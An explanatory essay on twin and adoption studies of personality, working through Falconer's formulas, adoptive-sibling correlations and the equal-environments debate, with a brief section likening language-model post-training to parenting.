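# Behavioral genetics on the limited lasting effect of parenting on personality, and what it suggests about training language models

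## How twins and adoptees are used to separate genes from upbringing

Behavioral genetics is the study of how genetic and environmental differences between people contribute to differences in how they behave. Its basic method is to compare relatives, including identical and fraternal twins, adopted children and the families who raise them, and occasionally twins who grew up apart. According to *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* (Plomin, 2023), the first twin and adoption studies of behavior appeared in the 1920s and dealt with the newly devised IQ test. Researchers later applied the same methods to personality, mental illness and schooling. They found that growing up in the same home makes adults barely more alike in personality. Since the 1990s, psychologists have argued over whether this means parents have little lasting influence on the kind of people their children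 become.

Children resemble the parents who raise them, but most parents also supplied the genes, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that upbringing caused it. Hart, Little and van Bergen (2021), in *Nurture might be nature*, discuss a widely reported study which found that adolescents with more books at home became more literate adults, and which concluded that home libraries boost adult skills. Parents who read well tend to own books and also pass on genes that affect reading, so the correlation could appear whether the books help a good deal or not at all. Hart and colleagues make the same criticism of a study which concluded that parents spread math anxiety to their children by helping with homework, and which recommended that anxious parents stop helping.

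Surveying more families of this sort does not solve the problem, because the same people provide both the genes and the home. Researchers need families in which genes and home environment vary separately. Matteson (2016), in *The Search is On for Missing Heritability*, calls twins an experiment of nature and adoption an experiment of society.

### Variance, correlation and heritability

Personality here means a person's enduring ways of thinking, feeling and behaving, which psychologists usually measure by questionnaire. Many questionnaires score five broad traits, the Big Five: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (orderliness and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and assertiveness), agreeableness (warmth and willingness to cooperate) and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and low mood). Others divide personality differently, but most of them have scales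 similar to extraversion and neuroticism.

Researchers then divide the variance of a trait into genetic and environmental parts. Variance measures how much people differ from one another, and it is the average of the squares of each person's distance from the mean. *What can we learn from twin studies* (Felson, 2014) analyzed an American twin survey that measured extraversion on a scale from 1 to 4, with a mean of 3.2. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and gives a typical distance from the mean, was 0.56, so the variance was about 0.31. Because variance describes a group, dividing it up doesn't show how much of one person's sociability came from their genes.

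A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For pairs of relatives, 0 means they are no more alike than two people picked at random, and 1 means you can work out one relative's score exactly from the other's. In a 2011 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan explains how to read the values in between. If identical twins raised apart correlate at 0.4 on a trait and you are one standard deviation above average, your best guess is that your twin is 0.4 standard deviations above average.

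Heritability is the share of a trait's variance, in a given population, that goes with genetic differences. *How to estimate heritability* (Barry, Walker and colleagues, 2022) stresses that an estimate from one time and place need not hold in another. Heritability is also far from the everyday sense of "genetic," as an online essay, *Heritability*, illustrates. Genes build arms, yet the number of arms a person has is hardly heritable, since nearly everyone has two and most exceptions come from accidents. Height is probably less heritable where many children go hungry, because differences in diet add to the variance.

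The rest of the variance is environmental, and behavioral geneticists split it according to its effect on siblings. The shared environment, written C (for "common"), covers all non-genetic influences that make people raised in the same home more alike. The non-shared environment, written E, covers everything non-genetic that makes them differ. These labels describe effects rather than the kinds of events that produced them, a distinction Plomin (2024) draws carefully in *Nonshared environment*. If their parents' divorce leaves one child withdrawn and another defiant, that difference counts toward E, even though both children experienced the divorce. E also includes chance and measurement error, such as when someone fills in a questionnaire on a bad day.

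### The twin formulas

Identical twins (monozygotic, or MZ) come from a single fertilized egg and have virtually the same genes. Fraternal twins (dizygotic, or DZ) come from two eggs and share on average half of the genes that vary among people, as ordinary siblings do. Both kinds of twins normally grow up in the same home at the same time.

Suppose that a person's score is the sum of a genetic part, a shared environmental part and a non-shared part, each independent of the others. Set the total variance at 1, so that A + C + E = 1. Here A stands for additive genetic effects, meaning that each gene raises or lowers the score by its own amount whatever the other genes are. Two people's scores can go together only through the parts they have in common. Identical twins have all of A and all of C in common:

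r(MZ) = A + C

Fraternal twins have half of A in common, and all of C:

r(DZ) = A/2 + C

Subtracting the lower line from the upper removes C and leaves r(MZ) − r(DZ) = A/2. Doubling both sides gives the heritability:

A = 2(r(MZ) − r(DZ))

Since C is whatever part of the identical twins' correlation A does not explain, C = r(MZ) − A, which works out as:

C = 2r(DZ) − r(MZ)

Finally, only the non-shared environment can make identical twins from one home differ, so:

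E = 1 − r(MZ)

These are Falconer's formulas. Most researchers now fit a statistical model to the twins' scores instead, but Felson notes that the logic is the same.

If identical twins correlate at 0.50 on a trait and fraternal twins at 0.35, then A = 2 × (0.50 − 0.35) = 0.30, C = 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, and E = 0.50. Genetic differences account for 30% of the variance, the shared environment for 20%, and everything else for 50%. If the shared environment had no effect, the fraternal twins would correlate at 0.25, half as much as the identical twins, rather than at 0.35. Hart and colleagues report correlations of 0.84 for identical twins and 0.46 for fraternal twins in how fast second-graders read words aloud, which give A = 0.76, C = 0.08 and E = 0.16.

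All of this depends on C being the same for both kinds of twins, which researchers call the equal environments assumption. Identical twins do lead more similar lives than fraternal twins. In Felson's survey they scored higher on every measure of environmental similarity, and the gap was widest for childhood, when the questions covered things like playmates, classrooms and dressing alike. This violates the assumption only if the similar treatment makes the twins more alike on the trait being studied and comes from their being identical twins. If two placid babies each get gentle handling because they are placid, the handling is one way their genes take effect, and heritability by definition includes it.

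If the equal-environments assumption fails and special treatment of identical twins adds an amount d to their correlation, the formulas overstate A by 2d and understate C by d. With d at 0.05, heritability would come out 0.10 too high and a true C of 0.05 would be estimated as zero. The failure therefore hides influence from the home as well as inflating the genetic share, which is the usual complaint. Felson judges the bias real but probably modest.

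The simple formulas also assume that people choose their mates at random with respect to the trait. If people tend to marry others like themselves, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, which raises their correlation, and the formulas count the increase as C. Mate choice can be far from random for education. *Conventional twin studies overestimate the environmental differences between families* reports a correlation of about 0.60 between mothers' and fathers' attainment in the families it examined. The formulas further assume that genes work the same way in every home. If a gene matters in strict households but not in relaxed ones, twin studies count the whole effect under A.

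### When the shared environment comes out negative

With correlations of 0.45 and 0.20, the formulas give A = 0.50, E = 0.55 and C = 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05. A share of variance cannot be negative, and there are two main possible explanations for this result.

One is chance, because the formula for C doubles the fraternal correlation and any error in it. With 400 pairs of each kind, the standard error of C in this example (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 0.10, so a true value of zero could easily come out at −0.05. Maes, Lapato and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic and Environmental Variation in Continuous Phenotypes in the ABCD Study*, had 772 pairs of American twins aged nine and ten, and estimated that they had good odds of detecting a shared environment only if it made up at least 30% of the variance. They also note that most twin analyses of the past 25 years have used models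 that cannot return a value below zero. Estimates that would have been negative become zero, but overestimates are not corrected, so an average over many such studies puts C too high.

Chance cannot explain why the fraternal correlation falls below half the identical one in large samples and across many traits. The usual explanation is non-additive genetic effects, which come from combinations of genes. These include dominance, in which one copy of a gene masks the other, and epistasis, in which different genes interact. Identical twins share every combination. Each fraternal twin inherits a separate random selection of the parents' genes, so the two are much less likely to share a combination than a single gene. They share about a quarter of the effect for dominance and for combinations of two genes, and about an eighth for combinations of three.

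Writing D for non-additive effects, and taking the figure of a quarter, the equations become:

r(MZ) = A + D + C

r(DZ) = A/2 + D/4 + C

Substituting these into the old formula for C gives C − D/2, which explains the negative number. If the home contributes nothing and D is 0.10, the formula returns −0.05, and A is 0.35. Identical twins then correlate at 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45 and fraternal twins at 0.175 + 0.025 = 0.20, as required. Maes and colleagues carry out this conversion for children's waist size, where identical twins correlated at 0.73 and fraternal twins at 0.34. Their model first estimated C at −0.09. When they replaced the shared environment with non-additive effects, the estimates were A = 0.57, D = 0.17 and E = 0.26.

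But other values fit the same two correlations. If C is 0.05, D is 0.20 and A is 0.20, the correlations are again 0.45 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins. Two correlations are not enough to estimate three unknowns, so anyone analyzing twins alone has to assume a value for one of them, usually by setting C or D to zero. Keller, Coventry and colleagues (2005) point out in *Widespread Evidence for Non-Additive Genetic Variation in Cloninger's and Eysenck's Personality Dimensions* that when twins show no sign of C, the most one can infer is that the shared environment is weaker than the non-additive effects pulling the other way. This matters for claims about parents, because a twin study that estimates the shared environment at zero may have missed a small effect, and only data from other kinds of relatives can show whether it did.

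### Twins reared apart and adoptive siblings

Identical twins raised apart share their genes and, ideally, nothing else, so their correlation estimates A + D directly. The amount by which the correlation for identical twins raised together exceeds it estimates C. Twins raised apart are rare. *Personality Similarity in Twins Reared Apart and Together* (Tellegen, Bouchard and colleagues, 1988) compared 44 identical and 27 fraternal pairs raised apart with 217 identical and 114 fraternal pairs raised together, using the same personality questionnaire for all of them. Half of the pairs raised apart had been separated by about ten weeks of age, and the median time before they met again was almost 34 years.

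Comparing identical and fraternal twins, raised together and apart, lets researchers test whether genes or upbringing makes twins alike. If only upbringing mattered, identical pairs would be no more similar than fraternal ones, and pairs raised together would be more similar than pairs raised apart. If only genes mattered, identical pairs would be more similar than fraternal ones, and being raised together would make no difference. Comparing twins raised apart also avoids the equal environments problem, because no parent is raising both twins.

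The design works only if the twins' homes are no more alike than homes picked at random, the twins parted early and have had little contact since, and the pairs who volunteer are not unusually similar. The last condition is hard to guarantee, because twins who have discovered a striking likeness have more reason to answer an advertisement. Some of Tellegen's pairs had also seen each other periodically as children.

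Adoptive siblings are the opposite case, since they grow up in one family but have no recent ancestors in common. If placement was random, they share no more genes than strangers do, so their correlation directly estimates C. Non-additive genetic effects cannot lower this estimate, because the siblings are not genetically alike. The table compares two readings of the earlier twin correlations of 0.45 and 0.20, one with no shared-environment effect and one with a small effect.

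| Pair | Expected correlation | If A = 0.35, D = 0.10, C = 0 | If A = 0.20, D = 0.20, C = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twins, same home | A + D + C | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Fraternal twins, same home | A/2 + D/4 + C | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Identical twins, different homes | A + D | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Fraternal twins, different homes | A/2 + D/4 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Adoptive siblings, same home | C | 0 | 0.05 |

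Comparing separated identical twins or adoptive siblings can in principle distinguish the two readings, which comparing twins raised together cannot, but the expected differences in correlation are small. With 44 pairs of separated identical twins, the standard error is about 0.12, far too large to tell a correlation of 0.45 from one of 0.40. A study would need about 1,600 pairs of adoptive siblings to distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from zero with confidence.

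Twin and adoption studies can agree closely on traits that the home clearly affects. *Beyond additive genetic effects* reports Norwegian data on school performance, with correlations of about 0.85 for identical twins and 0.50 for fraternal twins. The formula then gives a shared-environment estimate (C) of 0.15, which matches the correlation of about 0.15 between adoptive siblings in the same data.

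The age of the siblings also matters, because a study of children can't show whether a home's effect lasts into adulthood. Seven small studies had tested adoptive siblings as children and found an average IQ correlation of 0.25, in line with the estimates from twins at the time. In 1978, Sandra Scarr and Richard Weinberg tested 100 adoptive pairs aged 16 to 22 and found a correlation of −0.03. According to Plomin, two later studies of older siblings averaged −0.01.

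The main assumption of adoption studies is that agencies place children without regard to their birth parents' traits, but agencies have not always done so. *Heritability* quotes the behavioral geneticist Eric Turkheimer as saying that babies of the best-off birth mothers have tended to go to the most affluent adoptive families. Under such selective placement, two children in one adoptive home may carry somewhat similar genes, and their correlation will overstate C. Screening biases the estimate in the other direction. Agencies turn away applicants they consider unfit, so adoptive homes differ less from one another than homes in general do, which reduces the measured effect of the home. Studies of adoptive siblings therefore provide little evidence about the effects of neglect or severe poverty.

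Adoption studies have different weaknesses from twin studies, which is the best reason for using both. *Shared environmental influences on personality* (2013) fitted one model to twins and adoptees together. For most of its personality scales, a single set of estimates described both groups as well as separate sets did.

### Why people who train language models cite this research

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, and developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which will continue whatever text it receives but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Post-training then uses examples, preferences or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant with a recognizable manner. Some of the people who do this work compare post-training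 to child-rearing, and argue from the comparison that it shapes a model less deeply than pretraining does. As with genes and upbringing, the effects of the two stages are mixed together in the finished assistant. Behavioral geneticists must wait for twins and adoptions to occur, but a developer can give the same post-training to models with different pretraining, or different post-training to copies of a single base model, and compare the results.

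## How little growing up together makes adults alike in personality

In *Personality Resemblance in Adoptive Families*, Loehlin, Horn and Willerman (1981) summarize 13 twin studies of personality from 1935 to 1967, with about 2,000 identical and 1,400 same-sex fraternal pairs. The median correlations on personality questionnaires were 0.48 for identical twins and 0.24 for fraternal twins. From these, Falconer's formulas give a heritability of 0.48 and a shared-environment effect of exactly zero. Twins have the same parents, house and family income, and psychologists had long believed that such things shape personality. The zero means that none of them makes twins any more alike than their genes already do.

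John Loehlin and Robert Nichols drew attention to this result in a 1976 book about some 850 pairs of twins who had taken the National Merit Scholarship test in American high schools. According to Tellegen and colleagues, they also found that identical twins who had dressed alike or had other experiences in common were essentially no more similar than other identical twins. Loehlin and Nichols concluded that the environment accounts for at least half of the variance in personality, but that the environmental influences that matter are hardly more alike for twins than for strangers. Eaves and Young later reanalyzed the same twins' scores for extraversion and neuroticism. A model without genes did not fit the scores, and adding a shared environment to a model with genes and a non-shared environment did not improve the fit.

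All of these twins grew up together, so the results depend on the equal environments assumption. Tellegen and colleagues could check those results against data from twins raised apart, whose average age was about 41. Across the questionnaire's 11 main scales, the median correlation was 0.52 for identical twins raised together and 0.49 for identical twins raised apart. For fraternal twins, the medians were 0.23 and 0.21. Growing up in the same home raised the median correlation by only 0.02 or 0.03.

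Tellegen and colleagues fitted a single model to all four groups and estimated heritabilities between 0.39 and 0.58. Their estimates of C average 0.07 over the 11 scales, each with a standard error of around 0.1. Four of the 11 were zero, the lowest the model allowed, so the average is probably a little high. However, some of the separated twins had met as children, and any resulting likeness would make the estimates of C too low.

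### Adoptive families

The Texas Adoption Project studied 300 families that had adopted through a church-related home for unwed mothers. The families had 469 adopted children, who arrived within days of birth, and 167 biological children. Parents and older children filled in questionnaires by the psychologist Raymond Cattell, and one parent, usually the mother, rated every child in the family on 24 traits. Loehlin and colleagues compare their results with those of two smaller studies that Sandra Scarr led in Minnesota.

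Robert Plomin and colleagues ran a similar project in Colorado and published its personality results in 1998. They followed 240 adoptees from birth to age 16 and gave them the same questionnaire that their birth and adoptive parents had completed 16 years earlier. *The Lost Study* (Joseph, 2013) reports the figures. Joseph, a clinical psychologist and longtime critic of twin research, calls the study "lost" because textbooks seldom mention its main result. The table gives average or median correlations for the three projects.

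| Pair | Texas | Minnesota (two studies) | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoptive siblings | 0.04 | 0.01 and 0.07 | – |
| Adoptee and adoptive parent | 0.06 | 0.05 and 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Child and biological parent, same home | 0.06 | 0.15 (second study) | 0.07 |
| Adoptee and birth parent | 0.07 to 0.17 | – | 0.01 |

If scores on a trait follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, two strangers differ by 17 points on average. Two adoptive siblings whose scores correlate at 0.05 differ by about 16.5 points, and identical twins whose scores correlate at 0.50 differ by 12.

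The figures for adoptees and their adoptive parents are weaker evidence about upbringing than the figures for siblings. Joseph cites an argument by the psychologist Lois Hoffman that parents can shape a child without making the child resemble them. A calm parent who makes the child's world frightening may raise an anxious child, and an overprotective parent may raise a dependent one. Neither effect would produce a correlation between parent and child on the trait. But two children raised by the same frightening parent should both tend to be anxious, so this kind of effect would still make adoptive siblings alike, unless they reacted differently.

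Loehlin and colleagues tested a version of Hoffman's idea on their own data. They predicted each rated trait of the child from all of the parent's questionnaire scales at once, so a link between different traits, such as dominance in parents and introversion in children, would count. For adoptive pairs, the parent's scales typically explained about 1% of the variance in the child's trait. The highest figure was 5%, for predicting the child's dominance from the mother's scales.

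Poor measurement is a more serious problem in the Texas data. Two versions of a Cattell scale correlated at only 0.4 to 0.5 when the same children took both, so the true family correlations could be about twice as large as the observed ones. Parents also rated all their children on one scale and seem to have exaggerated the contrasts between them, which made siblings look less alike than they were.

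Loehlin and colleagues therefore repeated the parent–child analysis with only those children whose questionnaire scores roughly agreed with their parents' ratings. The median correlation rose to 0.14 with adoptive parents and 0.19 with biological parents. For extraversion, the correlation was close to 0.40 with biological parents and much lower with adoptive parents, as expected if genes influence the trait. For emotional stability, the two correlations were nearly equal, which suggests an influence of the home. Fewer than 50 biological pairs remained for each trait, so the differences between traits could easily be chance. Loehlin and colleagues concluded that growing up together has at least a small effect.

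Hardly any of the Texas adoptees were older than 14, and the Colorado adoptees were 16, so these correlations alone cannot show how alike adoptive siblings are at 40. But the children were still living with their families, and a family's influence should be near its strongest then.

### Exceptions, and what changes with age

Although the average effect of the shared home is small, Tellegen and colleagues found two traits on which it matters more. One was social closeness, meaning warmth and a liking for company, for which C was 0.19. Identical twins correlated at 0.57 on it if they grew up together and at 0.29 if they grew up apart. The other was positive emotionality, a broad trait close to extraversion, for which C was 0.22. They tentatively suggest that people respond to warmth with warmth, so members of a family become similarly warm. People tend to respond to dominance with submission,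 which would not make family members alike, and the scale for dominance showed no significant effect of the home.

*Shared environmental influences on personality* used the same questionnaire with adolescent twins and adoptees, and found significant effects on four scales:

- **Traditionalism** (endorsing traditional moral and family values): 26% of the variance
- **Absorption** (becoming engrossed in what one sees or imagines): 15%
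- **Harm avoidance** (preferring safety to thrills): 14%
- **Alienation** (feeling mistreated by other people): 10%

These effects are not negligible, since a shared environment of 26% is about half the size of a typical genetic share. But they include neither of Tellegen's exceptions, and Tellegen's estimate for harm avoidance was zero. With so many scales and such wide margins of error, some of the exceptions in both studies are probably due to chance. The effect on traditionalism is the most likely to be real. Tellegen and colleagues had expected one and estimated it at 12%, although their sample was too small to distinguish that from zero. Traditionalism is also the scale closest to religion and politics, where upbringing has a clearer effect.

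The difference between the two studies could also reflect age, because the adolescents still lived at home and Tellegen's separated twins had left home long before. The largest study of age trends cannot settle this. Briley and Tucker-Drob (2014), in *Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development*, combined 24 studies that tested the same siblings more than once, covering 21,057 sibling pairs from infancy to old age. They estimated that genetic differences account for nearly 70% of the variance in personality soon after birth. This share falls by about 1.3 percentage points a year until age 15 and very slowly after that, to roughly 40% in adulthood, while the non-genetic share rises. Tucker-Drob and Briley (2015) add that the trend is very similar for all the Big Five traits.

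But Briley and Tucker-Drob left the shared environment out of their models because earlier research had rarely found any effect of it. In such a model, likeness that comes from the home mostly adds to the estimated genetic share. Part of the drop in that share during childhood could therefore be a fading influence of the home. Their results do not show how C changes with age.

Briley and Tucker-Drob split the correlation between people's personality scores at two ages, about five and a half years apart, into a genetic and a non-genetic part. The non-genetic part was close to zero in early childhood and about 0.25 by age 30. So the non-genetic influences that make toddlers differ mostly fade within a few years, while those that make adults differ tend to persist.

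### Why twin studies give twice the heritability of family studies

In 2000 Eric Turkheimer summarized decades of such findings in three "laws" of behavioral genetics. The first is that all human behavioral traits are heritable, the second is that growing up in the same family has a smaller effect than genes do, and the third is that a substantial part of the variation in complex traits comes from neither genes nor families. These laws are generalizations with exceptions, and the second only ranks two influences, so it is consistent with a C of 0.10 as well as a C of zero.

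Tinca Polderman and colleagues (2015) pooled half a century of twin research on 17,804 traits, including diseases, body measurements and mental abilities. On average, heritability was 49% and the shared environment accounted for 17% of the variation. The personality studies above give about the same heritability but a much smaller effect of the shared environment.

In *Heritability of personality*, Vukasović and Bratko (2015) looked at personality alone and estimated its overall heritability at 0.40, using 62 independent results from more than 100,000 people. The estimate did not differ significantly by sex or by the model of personality used, but it was higher in twin studies (0.47) than in family and adoption studies (0.22).

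At least one of these figures must be inaccurate. The known problems with the methods bias the estimates in different directions, and some affect estimates of heritability but not of C.

| Problem | Estimated heritability | Estimated C |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twins get more similar treatment than fraternal twins | Too high in twin studies | Too low in twin studies |
| Genes act in combination (non-additive effects) | Too high in twin studies, too low in parent–child studies | Too low in twin studies, unaffected in adoptive siblings |
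| Parents and children take the test at different ages | Too low in parent–child studies | Unaffected in siblings of similar age |
| Questionnaires contain random error | Too low | Too low |
| Agencies match children to adoptive homes | Too high in adoption studies | Too high in adoption studies |
| Adoptive homes differ less than homes in general | Little affected | Too low in adoption studies |

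Plomin and colleagues favored non-additive effects as the explanation for their Colorado result. A child inherits only one copy of each gene from a given parent, so the two cannot share effects that depend on having a particular pair of copies. They share only some of the effects that depend on combinations of different genes. With the twin equations that include D, Falconer's formula for heritability returns

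2 × [(A + D) − (A/2 + D/4)] = A + 1.5D

while doubling the parent–child correlation returns A alone if D consists of dominance. If A is 0.22 and the twin formula gives 0.47, then D must be about 0.17. The full genetic share, A + D, would be 0.39, between the two published figures.

If non-additive genes explain the whole gap, the home should account for something like 9% of the variance. With A at 0.22, D at 0.17 and no shared environment, fraternal twins would correlate at about 0.15, but twin studies have typically found 0.24. Adding a C of about 0.09 makes up the difference and also raises the correlation for identical twins from 0.39 to 0.48, as observed. Falconer's formula would still give a C of zero, because the non-additive effects would cancel it out.

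Age differences may also explain part of the gap. Parents are usually decades older than the children they are compared with, and the genes that matter at 14 may differ somewhat from those that matter at 40. Matteson followed twins from 14 to 29 and found that the genetic influences at the two ages correlated at 0.75 on average. If the same figure held between parents and children, a true heritability of 0.47 would appear as 0.35 in a parent–child study. That would account for about half of the gap without non-additive effects or any influence of the home.

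Joseph prefers a third explanation, that twin studies are wrong because identical twins get more similar treatment than fraternal twins. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the whole gap, starting from correlations of 0.48 for identical twins and 0.24 for fraternal twins.

| Explanation of the whole gap | C | Identical twins raised apart | Adoptive siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
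| Non-additive effects | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Different ages of parents and children | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Special treatment of identical twins | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Observed | | 0.49 | 0.01 to 0.07 |

The special-treatment explanation does worst on both tests. It predicts a correlation of 0.22 between separated identical twins, but the observed correlation is more than two standard errors higher. The other two explanations are harder to tell apart, and a mixture of them fits reasonably well. Under any of the three, C is between zero and about 0.13.

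Joseph reads the Colorado study as showing that genes have no influence on the traits it measured, since adoptees correlated at only 0.01 with their birth parents. He objects that Plomin and colleagues turned this into a heritability of 14% by fitting a model, then used non-additive genetic effects to explain why the figure was so low. He calls the second step an ad hoc hypothesis that lets researchers conclude that genes matter whatever the correlation is. His criticism of the article's abstract is fair, because it left out the 0.01. But the model also used the study's ordinary families, where parents and children shared both genes and a home and still correlated at only 0.07. Parents and children resembled each other so little that comparing them is a poor test of where resemblance comes from. Joseph can't use the study as evidence for upbringing either, because adoptive parents and children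 correlated at 0.03.

### The dispute over equal environments

The argument about special treatment extends well beyond Colorado. Twin researchers usually reply that identical twins are treated alike because they behave alike, as in the example of the two placid babies. Joseph calls this reply circular because it assumes that genes make the twins behave alike, which is what the twin study set out to show. This is a fair logical objection, and studies of twins raised together cannot answer it on their own.

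In 2014, the criminologists Callie Burt and Ronald Simons similarly argued that twin studies overstate heritability and understate the environment's influence, and they urged criminologists to give up heritability research. In *Mathematical Proof Is Not Minutiae and Irreducible Complexity Is Not a Theory*, Wright, Barnes and colleagues (2015) replied that Burt and Simons had relied mainly on Joseph and had left out most of the more than 60 studies that tested the assumption. Wright and colleagues also simulated twin data that violated various assumptions. In most cases the resulting biases canceled out, and in the rest they were too small to change the general conclusions.

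A simulation can show how much bias a given violation would cause, but not how large the violations are among real twins. To find out, researchers check whether identical twins who are treated more alike become more alike. Loehlin and Nichols found almost no sign of this. Plomin, Willerman and Loehlin (1976), in *Resemblance in appearance and the equal environments assumption in twin studies*, asked mothers of 95 and then 111 pairs of young twins how easily people confused the two, and had them rate each twin on four traits. Identical twins who looked more alike were no more alike in personality. If anything, they were less alike, perhaps because mothers of children who are hard to tell apart dwell on the differences. This test is weaker than the one with separated twins because the twins were only about three and a half and the mothers made both sets of ratings.

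According to Wright and colleagues, Burt and Simons then changed their argument, saying that genes and environments are too entangled for anyone to separate their effects. Wright and colleagues answer that this is true for one person but not for differences across a population. They concede that the way researchers divide the variance can mislead. For example, the heritability estimate could include the effects of a parenting style that calms some children and upsets others, depending on their genes.

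Much of this dispute is about heritability, which matters less to the question of parents' influence than it may seem. Even if critics are right that special treatment makes heritability look too high, the formulas in the previous section show that only half of the excess belongs to the shared environment. The correlation between adoptive siblings, which does not depend on the assumption, also makes a large C unlikely.

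### Better measurement and evidence from DNA

Most of these studies rely on one questionnaire that people fill in about themselves. Random error in the answers makes relatives look less alike, so it lowers the estimates of both heritability and C. Briley and Tucker-Drob found an average reliability of 0.78 in the studies they combined, which means that about 22% of the variance was error. Dividing by 0.78 to correct for this error raises a heritability of 0.47 to 0.60, but raises a C of 0.05 only to 0.06.

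Asking several people about the same person averages out both random error and each rater's particular way of answering. Matteson cites two studies that did this and found heritabilities between 0.60 and 0.80. If genes account for that much of the variation observers agree on, at most 20% to 40% is left for all environmental influences combined. Even if better measurement doubled a very small estimate of C, the estimate would still be small.

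Researchers can estimate heritability from DNA without using twins. Matteson tested whether people who are not closely related are slightly more alike when they share slightly more of the common genetic variants. These people grew up in different homes, so the method doesn't rely on the equal environments assumption. Matteson found significant heritability at ages 17, 24 and 29 for aggression, harm avoidance, traditionalism and a broader trait of self-restraint. The estimates were around 20%, about half of those from twins for the same traits.

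Later, much larger studies have given lower figures. In 2025 Ted Schwaba and colleagues combined genetic data on the Big Five from up to 1.1 million people. Common variants accounted for about 5% to 9% of the variance in each trait, or 10% to 16% after correction for unreliable questionnaires.

Geneticists call the gap between these estimates and the higher ones from twin studies missing heritability. The method counts only the additive effects of common variants, so it misses rare variants and non-additive effects. Part of the gap may also exist because the twin estimates are too high. The gap does not show that the home accounts for the difference, because the method compares people from different families and so does not estimate the effect of a shared home (C).

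Schwaba and colleagues also had data on about 51,000 people from families in which more than one member took part, which bear on upbringing. Chance determines which of the parents' variants each child inherits. Suppose that a variant in the parents makes for a more orderly home, and that the orderly home makes children conscientious. The variant would then be associated with conscientiousness across families but not between siblings, who share the orderly home whether or not they inherited the variant. Associations between variants and educational outcomes shrink a good deal when researchers compare siblings. For personality they hardly shrank, which suggests that the features of a home that go along with the parents' genes have little effect on it. This test would miss the effect of a child-rearing practice unrelated to the parents' genes, though such a practice would still make adoptive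 siblings more alike.

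## Why a small share of variance does not mean no influence

Because adoptive siblings are so little alike as adults, many people conclude that parents have little lasting influence on personality. *Heritability* presents the reasoning as a matter of prediction. If you want to guess whether someone adopted at birth will become an anxious or a happy adult, it is hardly worth asking whether the adoptive parents divorced, took drugs or lost their tempers. If such things mattered much, people from the same home would resemble one another. Set out in steps, the inference is:

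1. The shared environment (C) explains little of the variance in adult personality.
2. Parenting is part of the shared environment.
3. A lasting effect of parenting would make children of one home alike.
4. So parenting has little lasting effect on personality.

The twin and adoption evidence, which puts C between zero and about 0.13, supports the first premise, at least for the kinds of families researchers have studied. But something that explains a small share of variance can still have a noticeable effect. The second premise covers only some parenting, since parents also treat siblings differently from each other, and the effects of those differences count toward the non-shared environment (E). The third premise does not hold for anything that every child receives.

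### From a share of variance to the size of an effect

Suppose that researchers could score every home on all the non-genetic features that affect a trait and that siblings have in common, giving each feature the weight it deserves. Call this score H, and scale both H and the trait to a standard deviation of 1. Then

trait = c × H + everything else

where c is the number of standard deviations by which the trait rises when H rises by one. Multiplying a score by c multiplies its variance by c². If H is independent of everything else, the home therefore contributes c² to the variance of the trait. That contribution is C, so

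c = √C

If C is 4% of the variance, then c = √0.04 = 0.2. A home one standard deviation better than average moves the child by 0.2 standard deviations, so children from homes at +1 and −1 differ by 0.4 standard deviations on average. About one home in six is at +1 or above, and about as many are at −1 or below. The table repeats the calculation for other values of C, with a typical heritability for comparison.

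| Share of variance | Effect of one standard deviation | Gap between +1 and −1 | The same gap on a scale with a standard deviation of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 3 points |
| C = 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 6 points |
| C = 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 9 points |
| C = 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 11 points |
| Heritability = 0.48 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 21 points |

When C is 0.04, genetic differences account for 12 times as much variance as the home, but a one-standard-deviation difference in genes has only about 3.5 times the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in the home. Shares of variance therefore make the home look weaker than it is. Still, six points is small compared with the average difference of 17 between two strangers.

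Parenting's own effect must be smaller than these figures, because H also includes the family's income, diet, neighborhood and schools, and siblings' influence on each other. If parenting accounted for half of a C of 0.04 and were unrelated to the rest, parenting that was one standard deviation better would move the child by √0.02, or 0.14, standard deviations. A single habit that accounted for a tenth of C would move the child by 0.06 standard deviations, about one point on the 15-point scale. Parenting's effect could exceed the figures for H only if good parents tended to provide homes that were worse in other ways, which seems unlikely, or if much of the effect came from treating siblings differently.

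Nobody has measured H, and "better" here means only whatever raises the trait. A parent who knew that C was 0.04 would know that something about homes matters a little, but not what to change.

### Treatments that every child receives

A practice adds to the variance of a trait only if some families follow it and others do not. If it raises the trait by b standard deviations, and a proportion p of families follow it, it accounts for

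b² × p × (1 − p)

of the variance. When every family follows it, p is 1 and the result is zero, however large b may be.

Language is a clear example. A baby born in Korea and adopted by a family in Minnesota grows up speaking English entirely because of where she was raised. But the other children in Minnesota grow up speaking English too, so a study of adoptees there would find almost no variance in who speaks it, and almost nothing for the home to explain. If the study also included families in Korea, the home would explain nearly all of the variance.

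Personality could depend on the home in the same way. Almost all parents feed their children, talk to them, comfort them and keep them out of danger. If a child needs this treatment to become an emotionally stable adult, twin studies of ordinary families will not show it. They also would not detect a change that affected everyone at once. If all the parents in a country became stricter, the next generation might be more conscientious on average without any change in C.

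Rare practices are nearly as hard to detect as universal ones. Solving the formula for effect size gives the largest effect a practice could have for a given C, assuming that it accounts for all of C and that parents who use it apply it to all their children.

| Families that follow the practice | Largest effect if C = 0.01 | If C = 0.04 | If C = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
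| One in ten | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| One in a hundred | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| All | No limit | No limit | No limit |

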